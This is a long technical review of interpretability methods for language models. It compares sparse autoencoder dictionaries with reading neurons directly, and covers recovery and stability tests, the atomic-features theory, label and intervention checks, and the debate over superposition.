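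A larger dictionary from these collections is not always better. On the attention outputs of Qwen3-1.7B, He and colleagues found that dictionaries with 65,000 latents preserved the model's predictions less reliably across layers than those with 16,000, at the same L0. They suspect splitting and absorption but did not test this. For the Gemma 3 models, researchers can check how much their results depend on the choice of dictionary by comparing several widths and sparsity levels at the same layer and, for some settings, several random starting points. McDougall and colleagues say they are now less excited about inventing new SAE architectures than about using existing ones on real problems, such as working out why a model behaves strangely.

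## Testing whether a dictionary has found real features

Training a sparse dictionary always produces latents, and some of them usually look meaningful. That alone does not show that the language model represents or uses the same features. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, surveyed 138 studies and argue that many apparent disagreements come from testing different claims, or the same claim under different conditions. They separate four claims:

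| Claim | Content | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery | The dictionary contains the directions that make up the activations | A match with a known set of directions, which requires artificial data |
| Meaning | A description of a latent captures when it fires | Correct predictions on new texts, including near misses |
| Faithfulness | The model's own computation uses the latent as described | Controlled interventions, plus tests of other routes to the same effect |
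| Usefulness | The latents help with some task | A gain over good alternatives that had the same information, with side effects measured |

Evidence for one claim about a latent is often weak evidence for another. Suppose a latent fires on angry reviews. Its label may be accurate, a classifier that uses it may work well, and amplifying it may make the model write more angrily, even if the model normally judges sentiment in some other way.

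### Recovery when the answer is known

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, so researchers use artificial data to test whether a dictionary can recover known ones. They choose a set of directions, generate vectors by adding up a few of them at a time, and train a dictionary on the vectors alone. They count how many of the original directions have a latent pointing nearly the same way. They usually measure this with cosine similarity, the inner product of two directions of length one, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

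The number of matches depends on how close a latent must be to a true feature. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2025) suggests allowing a third of the smallest angle between any two true features, which prevents a latent from matching more than one. If the closest pair is 60 degrees apart, a latent must come within 20 degrees of a feature, a cosine similarity of about 0.94.

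Recovery can be very sensitive to K, the number of latents allowed to be active. Lamsiyah and colleagues summarise an experiment from a later version of the same paper, with 128 features in 42 dimensions. Half the vectors combined three features and half combined 20. With a threshold of 0.9, a TopK dictionary with 8,192 latents recovered 98.4% of the features at K = 20, 24.2% at K = 30 and 23.4% at K = 50.

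Here 20 is also the largest number of features in any vector. With a larger K, a dictionary can probably rebuild a vector from several latents that each differ somewhat from the true features. Reconstruction error can't be used to detect this, because the lowest achievable error cannot increase as K rises. For a language model, nobody knows the right K or whether one number suits every token. The results differed at a threshold of 0.8, though, so some of the missed features may have had a fairly close latent.

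Chen and colleagues' own method does not require choosing K. It gives each group of latents a target for how often they should fire and adjusts their biases until they fire that often. It recovered every feature when the targets covered the features' true frequency, about 9% of vectors, but only 3.9% of the features when all the targets were too low. The method therefore still needs a reasonable guess about how common features are. All the features in this experiment were equally common, which is surely not true of language, so the experiment does not show which method works best on a real model.

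### Agreement between separate training runs

On a real model, researchers can at least check whether two training runs find the same directions. They train two dictionaries that differ only in their random starting weights and compare every latent in one with every latent in the other. They then pair the latents one to one and count the pairs whose cosine similarity is above a threshold, often 0.7. Chance would hardly ever produce such a match, because two random directions in 3,072 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

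Agreement is still indirect evidence, because two runs can share the same error. For instance, the training objective rewards the "animal" latent that fails to fire on dogs, so many runs may find it. Agreement also depends heavily on the dictionary's design. In the GPT-2 comparison described earlier, TopK runs agreed far less than runs with ReLU and an L1 penalty.

*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* varies the amount of training data instead, comparing small-data dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B with ones trained on 500 million tokens. A latent counts as reproduced if its encoder and decoder directions both match those of the same latent in the other dictionary, each with a similarity above 0.7.

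| Training tokens | Latents reproduced, BatchTopK | Latents reproduced, ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 16.9% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 28.9% | 47.3% |

Reconstruction converged far sooner. One ReLU dictionary recovered 99.3% of the loss after 5 million tokens and 99.5% after 500 million. A good reconstruction score is therefore weak evidence that another run would find the same latents.

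Looser definitions of a match can be misleading. At 5 million tokens, matching by encoder and matching by decoder gave the same partner for two thirds of the BatchTopK latents, but the average similarity of matched decoder directions was only 0.45. In one ReLU pair with a similarity between 0.4 and 0.6, one latent was labeled as cancer and medical research and the other as mathematics and code.

Even the strict figures may be too high. Two of the three example pairs in the paper have the same index number in both dictionaries, which suggests that the runs shared their random starting weights. Independent runs would probably agree less.

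The disagreement between runs may be less random than these numbers suggest. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* cites work by Gerasimov and colleagues (2026), who found that latents that change with the random start contribute little to the reconstruction and cluster in small subspaces that recur from run to run. On this account, different runs find the same regions of activation space but divide them differently.

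### The theory of atomic features

Results like these have led many researchers to doubt that there is a correct dictionary to find. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, argued against the idea that SAEs recover a unique and complete list of atomic features. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, defend a version of that idea. They assume that a model's representation of a text x is exactly

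f(x) = z₁(x)a₁ + z₂(x)a₂ + … + z_M(x)a_M

where the a's are fixed directions (the atoms), the z's are never negative, and at most K of them are above zero for any text. They also assume that the atoms do not overlap too badly, so that two different descriptions using K atoms each never give the same vector. The three directions in a plane from the start of this report meet that condition if only one feature is active at a time. They fail it if two can be active, because w₁ + w₂ + w₃ = 0.

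Their uniqueness theorem adds a further assumption, that every set of K atoms occurs together in some texts, with strengths that vary freely. It then compares the atoms with any other dictionary that reproduces the vectors exactly:

- No such dictionary gets by with fewer than K active latents per text.
- A dictionary with fewer entries than there are atoms needs at least 2K active latents for some texts.
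- A dictionary with the same number of entries and the same K is identical to the atoms, apart from their order.

This strong conclusion depends on strong assumptions. Real dictionaries never reproduce activations exactly, and many combinations of features never occur. For example, a text can't be about a dog without being about an animal. The theorem also doesn't establish whether a dictionary with more than M entries could do equally well with K active latents.

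The recovery principle is closer to practice, because it allows dictionaries that are too small and only approximate. Let pᵢ be the share of texts in which atom i is active, and let T(m) be the sum of these shares over all atoms beyond the m most common. If a dictionary with m latents has an error within a constant factor of the best possible, it closely matches every atom for which

pᵢ ≥ C · T(m)

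where C does not depend on m or M. Larger dictionaries therefore recover a growing list of atoms, starting with the most common. The proof requires the correct K and requires each atom to occur reasonably often without any given other atom.

Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee is weak. If the frequency of the i-th most common atom falls as 1/i², a dictionary a hundred times larger is guaranteed to recover only ten times as many atoms. Word frequencies fall roughly as 1/i, and if concept frequencies do the same, the theorem guarantees almost nothing. In simulations, though, dictionaries recovered far more atoms than the theorem guarantees.

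For features in a hierarchy, the theory guarantees less. Let p be the direction for "animal" and c the direction for "dog", with strengths z_animal and z_dog. For any number λ,

z_animal·p + z_dog·c = (z_animal + λz_dog)·p + z_dog·(c − λp)

If λ is positive, both latents on the right fire on the same texts as those on the left, so the data can determine when each latent fires but not the direction for "dog". If λ = −1, the right side is the absorbing dictionary from the previous section, in which the animal latent is silent on dogs. The theory excludes this case by assuming that a child feature is sometimes stronger than its parent, which would make the animal latent negative, and the rules forbid that. If dogs never activate "dog" more strongly than "animal", absorption remains possible. I expect whether the assumption holds to vary between concepts, and it can't be determined from the theorem.

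Other recovery theorems have similar gaps. Chen and colleagues prove that a version of their training method finds all the true features if the data follow their statistical model of sparse, nonnegative combinations. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* proves that, as the data grow, a dictionary trained on all of the data and one trained on a fixed fraction of it converge to the same directions. That proof assumes that both runs have the same objective, the measured losses converge, training finds the optimum, and the optimum is unique apart from the order of the latents. The last assumption is the main point in dispute for real activations.

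### Three predictions, tested on embedding models

If the theory is right, many latents in a small dictionary should reappear in every larger one, dictionaries trained on different texts should share latents, and large enough dictionaries should contain both parent and child features. Peng and colleagues tested these predictions on two embedding models, Google's gemini-embedding-2 and Nvidia's llama-embed-nemotron-8b, which turn a whole text into a single vector for uses such as search. They trained TopK dictionaries with 512 to 131,072 latents on about 90 million texts.

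On the first prediction, 72.6% of the directions in the 4,096-latent Gemini dictionary had a match above 0.7 in all five larger dictionaries. The figure for Nemotron was 69.4%. Larger dictionaries had about as many broad latents as smaller ones, plus a longer tail of narrow latents.

The second prediction was tested by comparing dictionaries with 16,384 latents trained on different collections of text, for example one on Wikipedia-based datasets and another on everything else. Between 26% and 59% of directions matched, compared with at most 15%, and usually about 1%, for principal component analysis.

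On the third, they looked for single latents that detect the first letters of words, the countries and continents of cities, and the ranks of biological classification. On average, detection at every level was best with 65,536 or 131,072 latents. Some parent features disappeared as the dictionary grew, then returned at larger sizes. For example, the best Gemini latent for words starting with "a" fired on 96% of words starting with "ab" in the smallest dictionary, 24% with 2,048 latents and 95% with 131,072.

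Using an analogy to molecules, Peng and colleagues attribute the dip to the feature splitting described earlier, in which latents each mix the parent with one child. A large enough dictionary has room for separate latents for the parent and each child. However, the dip disappeared when they gave the smaller dictionaries as many active latents as the largest ones, 128 instead of 32 or 64, which suggests that the main cause was too small a K. K can also be too large, which caused the problem in the artificial-data experiment.

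### How far this answers the charge of instability

The authors also retrained three Gemini dictionaries from different random starts:

| Latents | Matched in a run with another random start | Matched in every larger dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 470 (91.8%) | 303 (59.2%) |
| 4,096 | 3,564 (87.0%) | 2,974 (72.6%) |
| 32,768 | 17,856 (54.5%) | 15,881 (48.5%) |

Large dictionaries are unstable, as the critics say, and nearly half of the latents in the largest one here did not reappear. But the number of reproducible latents grew fivefold between the last two rows, as the recovery principle predicts. Common latents were also much more likely than rare ones to reappear in larger dictionaries. Instability therefore seems to affect mostly rare latents, which is still a problem for anyone looking for a rare concept.

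The evidence for the molecule analysis is weaker. The analysis treats the 131,072 latents of the largest Gemini dictionary as stand-ins for the atoms, but the retraining test only went up to 32,768 latents, where agreement was already falling. In one example, a latent from a small dictionary mixes the word "transform", the Transformers film franchise and electrical transformers. Rebuilding its direction took 17 latents from the largest dictionary, and the paper's diagram shows the five with the largest positive weights.

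Stable latents may also reflect how the texts cluster rather than the atoms of the model. If some topics are common in all large collections of text, dictionaries may keep finding them whatever units the model uses. Principal component analysis is a weak baseline here because it forces its directions to be perpendicular. Repeating the tests on an untrained embedding model would help separate the structure of the texts from what the model has learned.

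It is unclear whether the results carry over to models that generate text. An embedding summarises a whole text and is trained to be easy to compare with other embeddings. A residual stream has a vector for every token. These vectors also carry grammar, position and partial predictions of the next word, and often contain a few very large activations. An embedding is also the model's final output, so the tests cannot show whether later layers would use the directions found. Peng and colleagues name residual streams as the natural next step.

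*Towards Atoms of Large Language Models* (2025) develops a separate theory of atoms and tests it on three generative models, Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. More than 99.8% of its learned directions meet a mathematical condition for uniqueness, compared with 0.5% of neurons. But the condition concerns whether an activation has only one sparse description in a given dictionary, so a second run could still produce a different dictionary that also meets it. The poor agreement between TopK runs on GPT-2 is a reason for caution, though the L1 results suggest that some of this instability comes from the training method. The evidence for atomic features is currently much better for embedding models than for generative ones.

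### Whether a label describes its latent

A label is a hypothesis about when a latent fires, so a tester can check it by predicting the latent's activity on texts that weren't used to write the label. These texts should include near misses, which for a latent labelled "sarcasm" might be sincere insults and sincere praise. Lamsiyah and colleagues also recommend checking whether the label fits unrelated latents equally well, which would make it too vague to identify this one.

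The same approach can show that a label overstates what a latent represents. If a latent seems to represent reasoning, researchers can insert phrases typical of reasoning, such as "let me check", into texts that contain none, and rewrite passages of reasoning without those phrases. If the latent activates when the phrases are present and not when they are removed, it is responding to wording rather than reasoning.

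Intruder detection tests a latent without a label. A person or a language model sees, for example, five texts, four of which activate the latent, and has to pick the one that doesn't. Random guessing succeeds 20% of the time. A badly written label can't lower the latent's score, but a latent that responds to one common word passes easily. If the four texts come from the latent's strongest activations, the test also doesn't assess weaker activations or detect texts on which the latent should activate but doesn't.

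Automated label scores are an uncertain guide to a dictionary's quality. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, choosing training vectors that were as far apart as possible raised the label score in 79% of comparisons with random selection, but generally made the reconstruction worse. More training data did not reliably improve the labels.

A more serious problem appeared when Heap and colleagues tested untrained models. They gave a transformer random weights, ran ordinary text through it, trained a dictionary on the activations and scored the labels as usual. In several settings, according to Lamsiyah and colleagues, total scores were similar for random and trained transformers. This can happen because even a random transformer starts with a different vector for each token and keeps much of that difference in later layers, so a dictionary can find latents that fire on particular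 words, which are easy to label.

The result shows that those scores can be high without any learned computation, so a high score must be compared with a random model's score before it counts as evidence about what training produced. The result does not show that latents from trained models are meaningless. A related control, which the survey credits to Korznikov and colleagues (2026), randomises parts of the dictionary instead. If a dictionary with random directions scores as well as a trained one, the score is not evidence for the learned directions.

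### Whether the model uses what the dictionary found

The most common test of faithfulness is the one from the previous section, inserting the reconstruction and measuring how much the predictions suffer. Because loss recovered can make the damage look small, Gao and colleagues converted the damage into training compute:

1. Measure the model's loss with the reconstruction inserted.
2. Use a scaling curve, which relates loss to training compute for similar models, to find how much compute would produce a model with that loss.
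3. Divide by the compute that went into the original model.

Suppose a model has a loss of 2.0, which rises to 2.2 when the dictionary's reconstruction replaces the activations and to 12 when zeros replace them. Loss recovered is then 98%. But loss falls slowly as training compute increases. If loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05, a 10% higher loss corresponds to training with 1.1⁻²⁰, or about 15%, of the original compute. The earlier figure of a tenth for GPT-4 comes from the same kind of calculation, for a dictionary on a single layer.

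Compute recovered gives a better sense of how much is missing, but it doesn't show what is missing. The dictionary may lack important features, or its errors may disturb later layers in ways that have little to do with any feature. The metric is also an average over all text and doesn't evaluate individual latents.

To test one latent, researchers change its activation and see what happens to the output. The reconstruction error can easily spoil this test. Write the original vector as

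h = b + Dz + e

where e is the part that the dictionary fails to rebuild. If a researcher changes the activations from z to z′ and inserts b + Dz′, the model loses e as well. Suppose h has length 10 and the dictionary explains 90% of its squared length. Then e has length √10, or about 3.2, while switching off a latent with an activation of 1 moves the vector by only 1. Most of the measured effect could come from the missing error. The remedy is to put e back:

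h′ = b + Dz′ + e = h + D(z′ − z)

The edit now changes the vector only along the chosen latents' directions, and if z′ = z, the model runs exactly as before. The edit may still produce a vector that the model would never produce on its own, especially if the change is large. Lamsiyah and colleagues suggest controls including random directions of the same length, replacement values that occur naturally, and a check for effects on unrelated behaviour.

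Even a well-controlled edit can succeed for the wrong reason. Lamsiyah and colleagues give a small example based on an argument by Makelov and colleagues (2024). An activation has three entries, and the rest of the model outputs the sum of the second and third. Input A gives (2, 0, 1) and input B gives (0, 0, 0), so the outputs are 1 and 0. The first entry differs between the inputs but does not affect the output. The second could affect the output but is zero for both inputs, so the difference in output comes entirely from the third.

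A latent with direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2 distinguishes A from B, so it could easily get a convincing label. Copying A's component along v into B adds (1, 1, 0), and the output becomes 1, exactly as for A. This appears to show that the model uses v, but the third entry, which the model does use, has not changed. The output changed because the edit copied information from an entry that the model ignores into one that is normally idle. Copying the first two entries separately would reveal this, because neither copy changes the output on its own.

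Conversely, switching off a latent that the model normally uses may have no effect if the model can compute the same thing by another route. A convincing case for faithfulness therefore needs tests of the route the model normally uses as well as a successful edit.

### Usefulness as a separate claim

A latent can be useful for a task even if the account of how the model uses it is wrong. To show that this usefulness comes from the dictionary, researchers need to compare it with simpler methods, such as a probe trained directly on the activations, using the same labels and the same amount of tuning.

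The result also depends on the task. Latents that track a text's language help control a chatbot's output language, but removing them can improve search across languages. The set-up can matter as much as the latents. In one experiment that Lamsiyah and colleagues reanalysed, amplifying sentiment-related latents in Gemma 2 2B raised a classification score from 45.3 to 82.5 with one prompt. With another prompt, the model scored 86.4 without amplification, and the same method added only three points.

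## Reading neurons directly, and the dispute over superposition

The simplest alternative to a sparse dictionary is to read the model's own neurons, which need no extra training and leave no reconstruction error. Most researchers stopped studying individual neurons around 2023 because too few made sense. In October and November 2026, an essay and a technical study from the company Goodfire, followed by a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, argued that this had been a mistake. The essay also denies that superposition was ever the right explanation for the confusing neurons.

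### Why researchers left neurons

Very low interpretability scores turned the field away from neurons. A person rated neurons and dictionary latents from the one-layer model of 2023 without knowing which were which, and the latents did far better, according to Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components*. The median neuron scored 0 out of 14, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. The latents also did better when one language model wrote the descriptions and another used them to predict activations. In his Goodfire essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata recalls the median score of 0 and a result from a project he started at OpenAI, also in 2023, in which about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable by the most generous measure.

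Both results may reflect the models and tools of 2023 as much as neurons in general. The one-layer model had 512 neurons to cover all the text it was trained on, while the largest Gemma 3 model has about 1.3 million. But size can't be the whole explanation. Cammarata expects small networks to have broad but coherent neurons, and a rater should be able to form some hypothesis about such a neuron.

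### What a gated neuron computes

The neurons in most current language models are also more complicated than the ReLU neurons of the toy models. They are called SwiGLU neurons, and each reads the residual stream along two directions instead of one. Let x be the stream vector as it enters the MLP layer, after a rescaling step. The neuron has a gate direction g, an "up" direction u and a write direction w:

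a = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)

SiLU(t) = t / (1 + e⁻ᵗ)

output = a w

SiLU is a smooth relative of the ReLU. It leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero. Four cases show how the two readings combine:

| Gate reading g · x | Up reading u · x | SiLU of the gate reading | Activation a |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2.86 | 5.72 |
| 3 | −2 | 2.86 | −5.72 |
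| −3 | 2 | −0.14 | −0.28 |
| −3 | −2 | −0.14 | 0.28 |

A neuron can activate strongly only when its gate reading is positive. The sign of the up reading then determines whether the neuron adds w to the stream or subtracts it. Researchers call the two signs the neuron's poles and usually describe each separately, since different texts produce them.

Ignoring the sign can make a neuron look meaningless. The Anthropic fellowship study *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that helps the model produce the word "John", whether the text is about John the Ripper, a program for cracking passwords, or about the Gospel of John. Its gate is open only when its activation is negative, so it contributes −w, and anyone reading w would get the meaning backwards. An earlier automated description, based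 on what makes the neuron fire, does not mention John.

The direction w is the same on every token, and only its multiplier changes. This fixed direction makes a neuron's output easier to study than its input. It also let Shone and Dunlap (2026) try neurons as ready-made detectors and steering vectors in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*.

### From strong activations to modes

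In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) turned this into a full procedure for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open mixture-of-experts (MoE) model. Each MLP layer in the model consists of many small MLPs called experts. A router sends each token to a few of them, and a separate shared expert processes every token.

To decide which activations to describe, they kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts on each token and set the other 92.2% to zero, leaving the shared expert unchanged. The model's loss rose by 2.9%. On the illustrative scaling curve used earlier for dictionaries, that corresponds to training with about 56% of the original compute. The GPT-4 dictionary reduced that model to the equivalent of about a tenth of its training compute, even though it replaced activations at only one layer. The comparison is rough because the models and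 scaling curves differ, but sparsified neurons clearly preserve a lot of the model's ability.

They found that most of a neuron's influence comes from activations above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd. They therefore collect texts from these two tails and trace a small circuit for each strong firing, looking upstream for the neurons that drove it and downstream for the later neurons that use the output. If an upstream neuron has activation aⱼ and write direction wⱼ, it directly contributes aⱼ(wⱼ · g) to the gate reading and aⱼ(wⱼ · u) to the up reading, apart from the rescaling.

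They then group these small circuits into what they call modes. Suppose 100 strong firings of one neuron fall into two sets. In 90 of them, upstream neurons for American states drive the neuron and downstream neurons for place names respond. In the other 10, the upstream neurons concern storms and the downstream neurons concern damage. That neuron has two modes. Texts that look unrelated belong to the same mode if the model processes them in the same way, and similar texts can belong to different modes.

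Most neurons in the study had either a single mode or one whose causal effect was far larger than that of the others. Neurons with more than one mode had only a few. The paper acknowledges that some neurons were genuinely polysemantic.

One of its examples is a neuron for Colorado with a rare mode for tornadoes. The two are plausibly related because Colorado has tornadoes, but also because both words end in "ado". People can easily find a connection between two things once they know that both share a neuron, so a count of "related" jobs needs a rule for relatedness set in advance, or at least a comparison with pairs of jobs drawn from different neurons.

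### Writing a description and testing it

An AI agent then experiments on the neuron and writes a short description of it. The agent can write a new passage, run it through the model and revise the description if the neuron doesn't activate, which a person reading a fixed list of examples can't do. Tigges and colleagues check the descriptions with several tests that differ a lot in difficulty.

Detection is the easiest test. A second language model, the judge, reads the description and a passage and predicts whether the neuron will fire. It was right 95% of the time when the comparison was with random text. A random passage is almost never about the *Titanic*, ocean voyages or ships of any kind, so a description that is much too broad would score about as well as an exact one. Near misses, such as passages about other shipwrecks, make the test harder.

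Accuracy on such a test is also weak evidence of how well the description would detect the neuron's firing in ordinary text. Suppose a neuron fires on one passage in a thousand, and the judge misses 5% of those passages and wrongly flags 5% of the others. Out of 100,000 passages, the judge will correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag 4,995, so fewer than 2% of its flags will be right.

More importantly for the dispute, a polysemantic neuron could pass a detection test. "Fires on legal text, DNA sequences and Hebrew" is a concise and accurate description of the kind of neuron that led researchers to use dictionaries. High detection accuracy shows that a neuron's strong firings are predictable, which is useful, but not that they have anything in common.

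Simulation is a stricter test. The judge predicts the neuron's activation on each token, and the researchers replace the real values with the predicted ones. In the high-activation regime, this undid 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron. For instance, if removal raised the loss by 0.10 and the best possible repair would lower it by 0.08, the simulation would lower it by about 0.058. This is the most convincing of the description tests because the predictions must have the right strengths in the right places, and they are scored by their effect on the model's own loss. But it tests only one neuron at a time. Errors would accumulate if thousands of neurons were replaced with simulations, so the 73% isn't the share of the model that the descriptions explain.

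In the last test, the agent writes text to activate the neuron as strongly as possible. Its text produced a stronger activation than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This shows that the description captures what activates the neuron most strongly, although for a neuron with several functions, the agent could pass the test by knowing only one of them.

Goodfire sells interpretability products and services, so it has a commercial interest in concluding that models are understandable. It has no obvious stake in favoring neurons over dictionaries, and if anything it has leaned toward dictionaries. Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* presented an SAE-based interface, which the company retired in February 2026. Goodfire has also published an atlas of the neurons, so outsiders can check its descriptions.

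### The claim that networks are already clean

Cammarata's essay is bolder and more informal than the technical study, and he calls it a working hypothesis. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of neuron poles have a single main job, some with minor side jobs close to it. About 7% have a pair of related jobs, and he cannot yet explain the remaining 2 to 4%. He reports similar results for models with trillions of parameters.

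He explains neurons that look polysemantic by a pattern he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron starts by detecting one pattern and extends to related ones during training. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". The first and last patterns would look unrelated to someone who saw only the finished neuron, but each step between them was small.

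Recursive generalization and superposition give different reasons why concepts share a neuron. Under superposition, a network that runs short of neurons puts unrelated concepts together because they rarely occur at the same time, whereas under recursive generalization it puts concepts together because they were already close. If Cammarata is right, we can learn from which concepts share a neuron. If superposition is the reason, we can learn little from the grouping that training happened to find, because many others would have worked almost as well.

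Cammarata's strongest evidence comes from InceptionV1, an image-recognition network in which early interpretability researchers found both clear neurons and confusing ones. Almost no neuron in its last layer was easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained the network with later architectural improvements that help deep layers learn, keeping the size and training data the same, and reports that 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The small networks had coarser neurons, such as one for all cars, while the large ones had separate neurons for many kinds of car. If unrelated concepts shared neurons because there were too few to go around, the smallest networks should have been the most confusing, but he says they were not.

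Cammarata has also withdrawn his reading of the best-known example of superposition. In 2019 he and Chris Olah found a circuit in InceptionV1 in which a car feature appeared to spread into a set of dog neurons in the next layer. *Zoom In*, the 2020 article that introduced many researchers to the study of circuits, presented this as superposition, with the network storing "car" as a combination of dog neurons for later neurons to read. Cammarata now says that nothing reads that combination. Superposition is a way of storing information, and stored information has no effect unless a later part of the network retrieves it. He adds that it was the only such circuit they ever saw, and that he knows of no other published example.

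The retraction removes a well-known piece of evidence for superposition but doesn't affect the evidence from toy models and dictionaries. The retraining result also needs careful reading, because a layer full of readable neurons can still carry information that no single neuron shows. There is a precedent from 2022, when Anthropic changed the nonlinear function in its language models and found that more neurons became interpretable. The summary in *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)* warns that the change may have hidden other features, making some that were already hard to interpret even harder. The researchers took their results as moderate evidence *for* superposition.

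*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) provides some direct evidence of this. Gorton trained SAEs on the early layers, where the neurons were already fairly easy to interpret. The SAEs found additional curve detectors that filled gaps among those already known from individual neurons, and they split some polysemantic neurons into simpler parts. Someone defending neurons could reply that a curve between two known orientations activates both neighbouring detectors, so the network may not treat it as a separate feature, but this wouldn't explain the result for polysemantic neurons. Cammarata's architectural explanation concerns the late layers, so it is compatible with Gorton's findings.

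### Thresholds and weak activations

Cammarata says in a long note that the 90% figure depends on how one counts. Including weak activations widens the range of things a neuron responds to. A neuron for Donald Trump also responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people around him, and a neuron for the *Titanic* responds weakly to other voyages, steam engines and technology of the period. If he considers only strong activations, the share of neurons that are not arbitrary mixtures comes out closer to 97%, though from small samples.

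Researchers also commonly define "strong" activation in two ways, as a share of the neuron's maximum or as a top percentile of tokens, and these can give quite different answers. Suppose a *Titanic* neuron reaches 10 on mentions of the ship (one token in 100,000), 3 on other voyages (one in 2,000) and 1 on steam-age technology (one in 100). Counting only activations above half the maximum leaves just the mentions of the ship. Taking the top 3% of tokens includes all three categories, and since they make up just over 1% of tokens, nearly two thirds of the sample will be tokens that activate the neuron even more weakly. The percentile rule is therefore the stricter test of whether a neuron responds to only one thing when that thing is rare, but it may be more lenient for a neuron that fires constantly.

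Counting poles instead of neurons also raises the share that is clean. If 90% of poles are clean and the two poles of a neuron are independent, both are clean in about 81% of neurons. Even those neurons may represent two features, one for each sign. "Toy Models of Superposition" (2022) found this arrangement in its models, with two features stored in opposite directions along one dimension, and counted it as superposition. So a network in which every pole represents exactly one feature could still hold up to twice as many features as it has neurons.

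The measurement tool can also make a neuron seem to have more functions than it does. When the *Titanic* neuron fired in apparently unrelated places, Cammarata found that it was often predicting "boat" as the next word. The tool had missed this because it only looked at the preceding text. This supports his view that some apparent polysemanticity comes from poor tools. Labels based on a neuron's inputs should therefore be checked against its output.

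The 2.9% rise in loss is only partial evidence of whether weak activations matter to the model. Loss is an average over all tokens, most of which are easy to predict, so a small rise can hide serious damage to a rarer ability. Tigges and colleagues describe restoring reasoning with "double-negative" activations, the small positive activations a gated neuron produces when the readings from its gate and up directions are both negative (last row of the table above). Some weak activations therefore seem to be useful to the model.

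The sparsity result also looks less impressive once all the active neurons are included. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, point out that Goodfire's 7.8% leaves out the shared expert. With its 512 neurons included, the model keeps 832 of 4,608, or 18%. Ranking all the neurons together brings this down to 12% for the same rise in loss. They then applied the same limit of 2.9% to 23 open models:

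| Family | Sizes compared | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 |

These models are dense, so every token passes through every neuron. The share of neurons needed falls with size, from 37.9% to 21.5% in Gemma 3, but the number needed rises because the total grows much faster than the share falls. Gemma 3 27B needs about 4,600 neurons per layer. The Qwen-Scope dictionaries use 50 or 100 latents per token at each layer, though they represent the residual stream and also lose information.

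The same group found that neurons in two MoE models looked selective partly because of the router. Each expert receives only the tokens the router sends it, so its neurons' strongest activations fall on few distinct tokens. When the researchers grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering algorithm instead, the neurons looked almost as selective. They haven't run this check on the model Goodfire studied, where routing depends much less on token identity. Despite the title of their post, they have so far tested only sparsity. They plan a labelling study of the 90% claim, which would bear on whether neurons are clean in Cammarata's sense.

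### Which findings superposition would also predict

Superposition depends on features being sparse, so if it occurs, neurons will often be sparse too. Suppose a layer has 4,096 neurons and 40,000 unrelated features, each feature uses 8 neurons, and 40 features are active on a given token. At most 320 neurons are then active, the same number that Goodfire kept. Yet each neuron serves about 78 unrelated features on average, so the layer is far from clean. Sparsity on each token is therefore almost no evidence against superposition. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) finds that neurons are as sparse a basis as SAEs, which is a good practical reason to try neurons first but also almost no evidence against superposition.

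Sparsity does rule out the possibility that neurons are no better than arbitrary directions. Randomly rotating a layer's activations makes each new coordinate a mix of thousands of neurons. The values then roughly follow a bell curve, and the largest 7.8% by magnitude hold only about 38% of the squared length, so discarding the rest would probably ruin the model.

Tigges and colleagues include random-direction baselines in their circuit analysis, which are useful mainly as a check on the method. If random directions produced equally tidy sets of modes, the grouping procedure would be finding order in anything. If neurons do better, that confirms their special status, which both sides already accept, but it doesn't show whether a learned dictionary does better still. None of the study's headline figures measures an advantage over random directions or over a dictionary.

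The small number of modes is stronger evidence against superposition. In the imagined layer, a typical neuron would have dozens of modes, driven by different upstream neurons and used by different downstream ones. Goodfire mostly found one dominant mode per neuron. This is compatible with superposition only if a neuron's other functions lie mainly in its weaker activations, or in modes too rare to appear in the sample. Either is possible. For example, each feature might have one neuron that responds strongly to it and many that respond weakly, in which case a method that collects strong activations would detect only the strongly responding neuron.

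Recursive generalization is hard to separate from superposition, because superposition can also put related features on the same neuron. In the toy models, features that tended to occur together ended up side by side when there wasn't room to keep them apart. The way sharing arises would distinguish the two accounts. Cammarata's account predicts that a neuron's jobs appear one after another, each close to an earlier one, and researchers can test this with copies of a model saved at different points in training. He reports that the pattern held everywhere he looked, including in the least legible neurons when he retrained the original InceptionV1 architecture. A systematic count by people who don't know which account each case supports would be much stronger evidence.

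### What a neuron writes

In the fellowship study, Shone and Dunlap approach the same question by examining what neurons output, because a neuron can fire on unrelated inputs and still always make the same contribution, as the John neuron does. They find that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts to the residual stream at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

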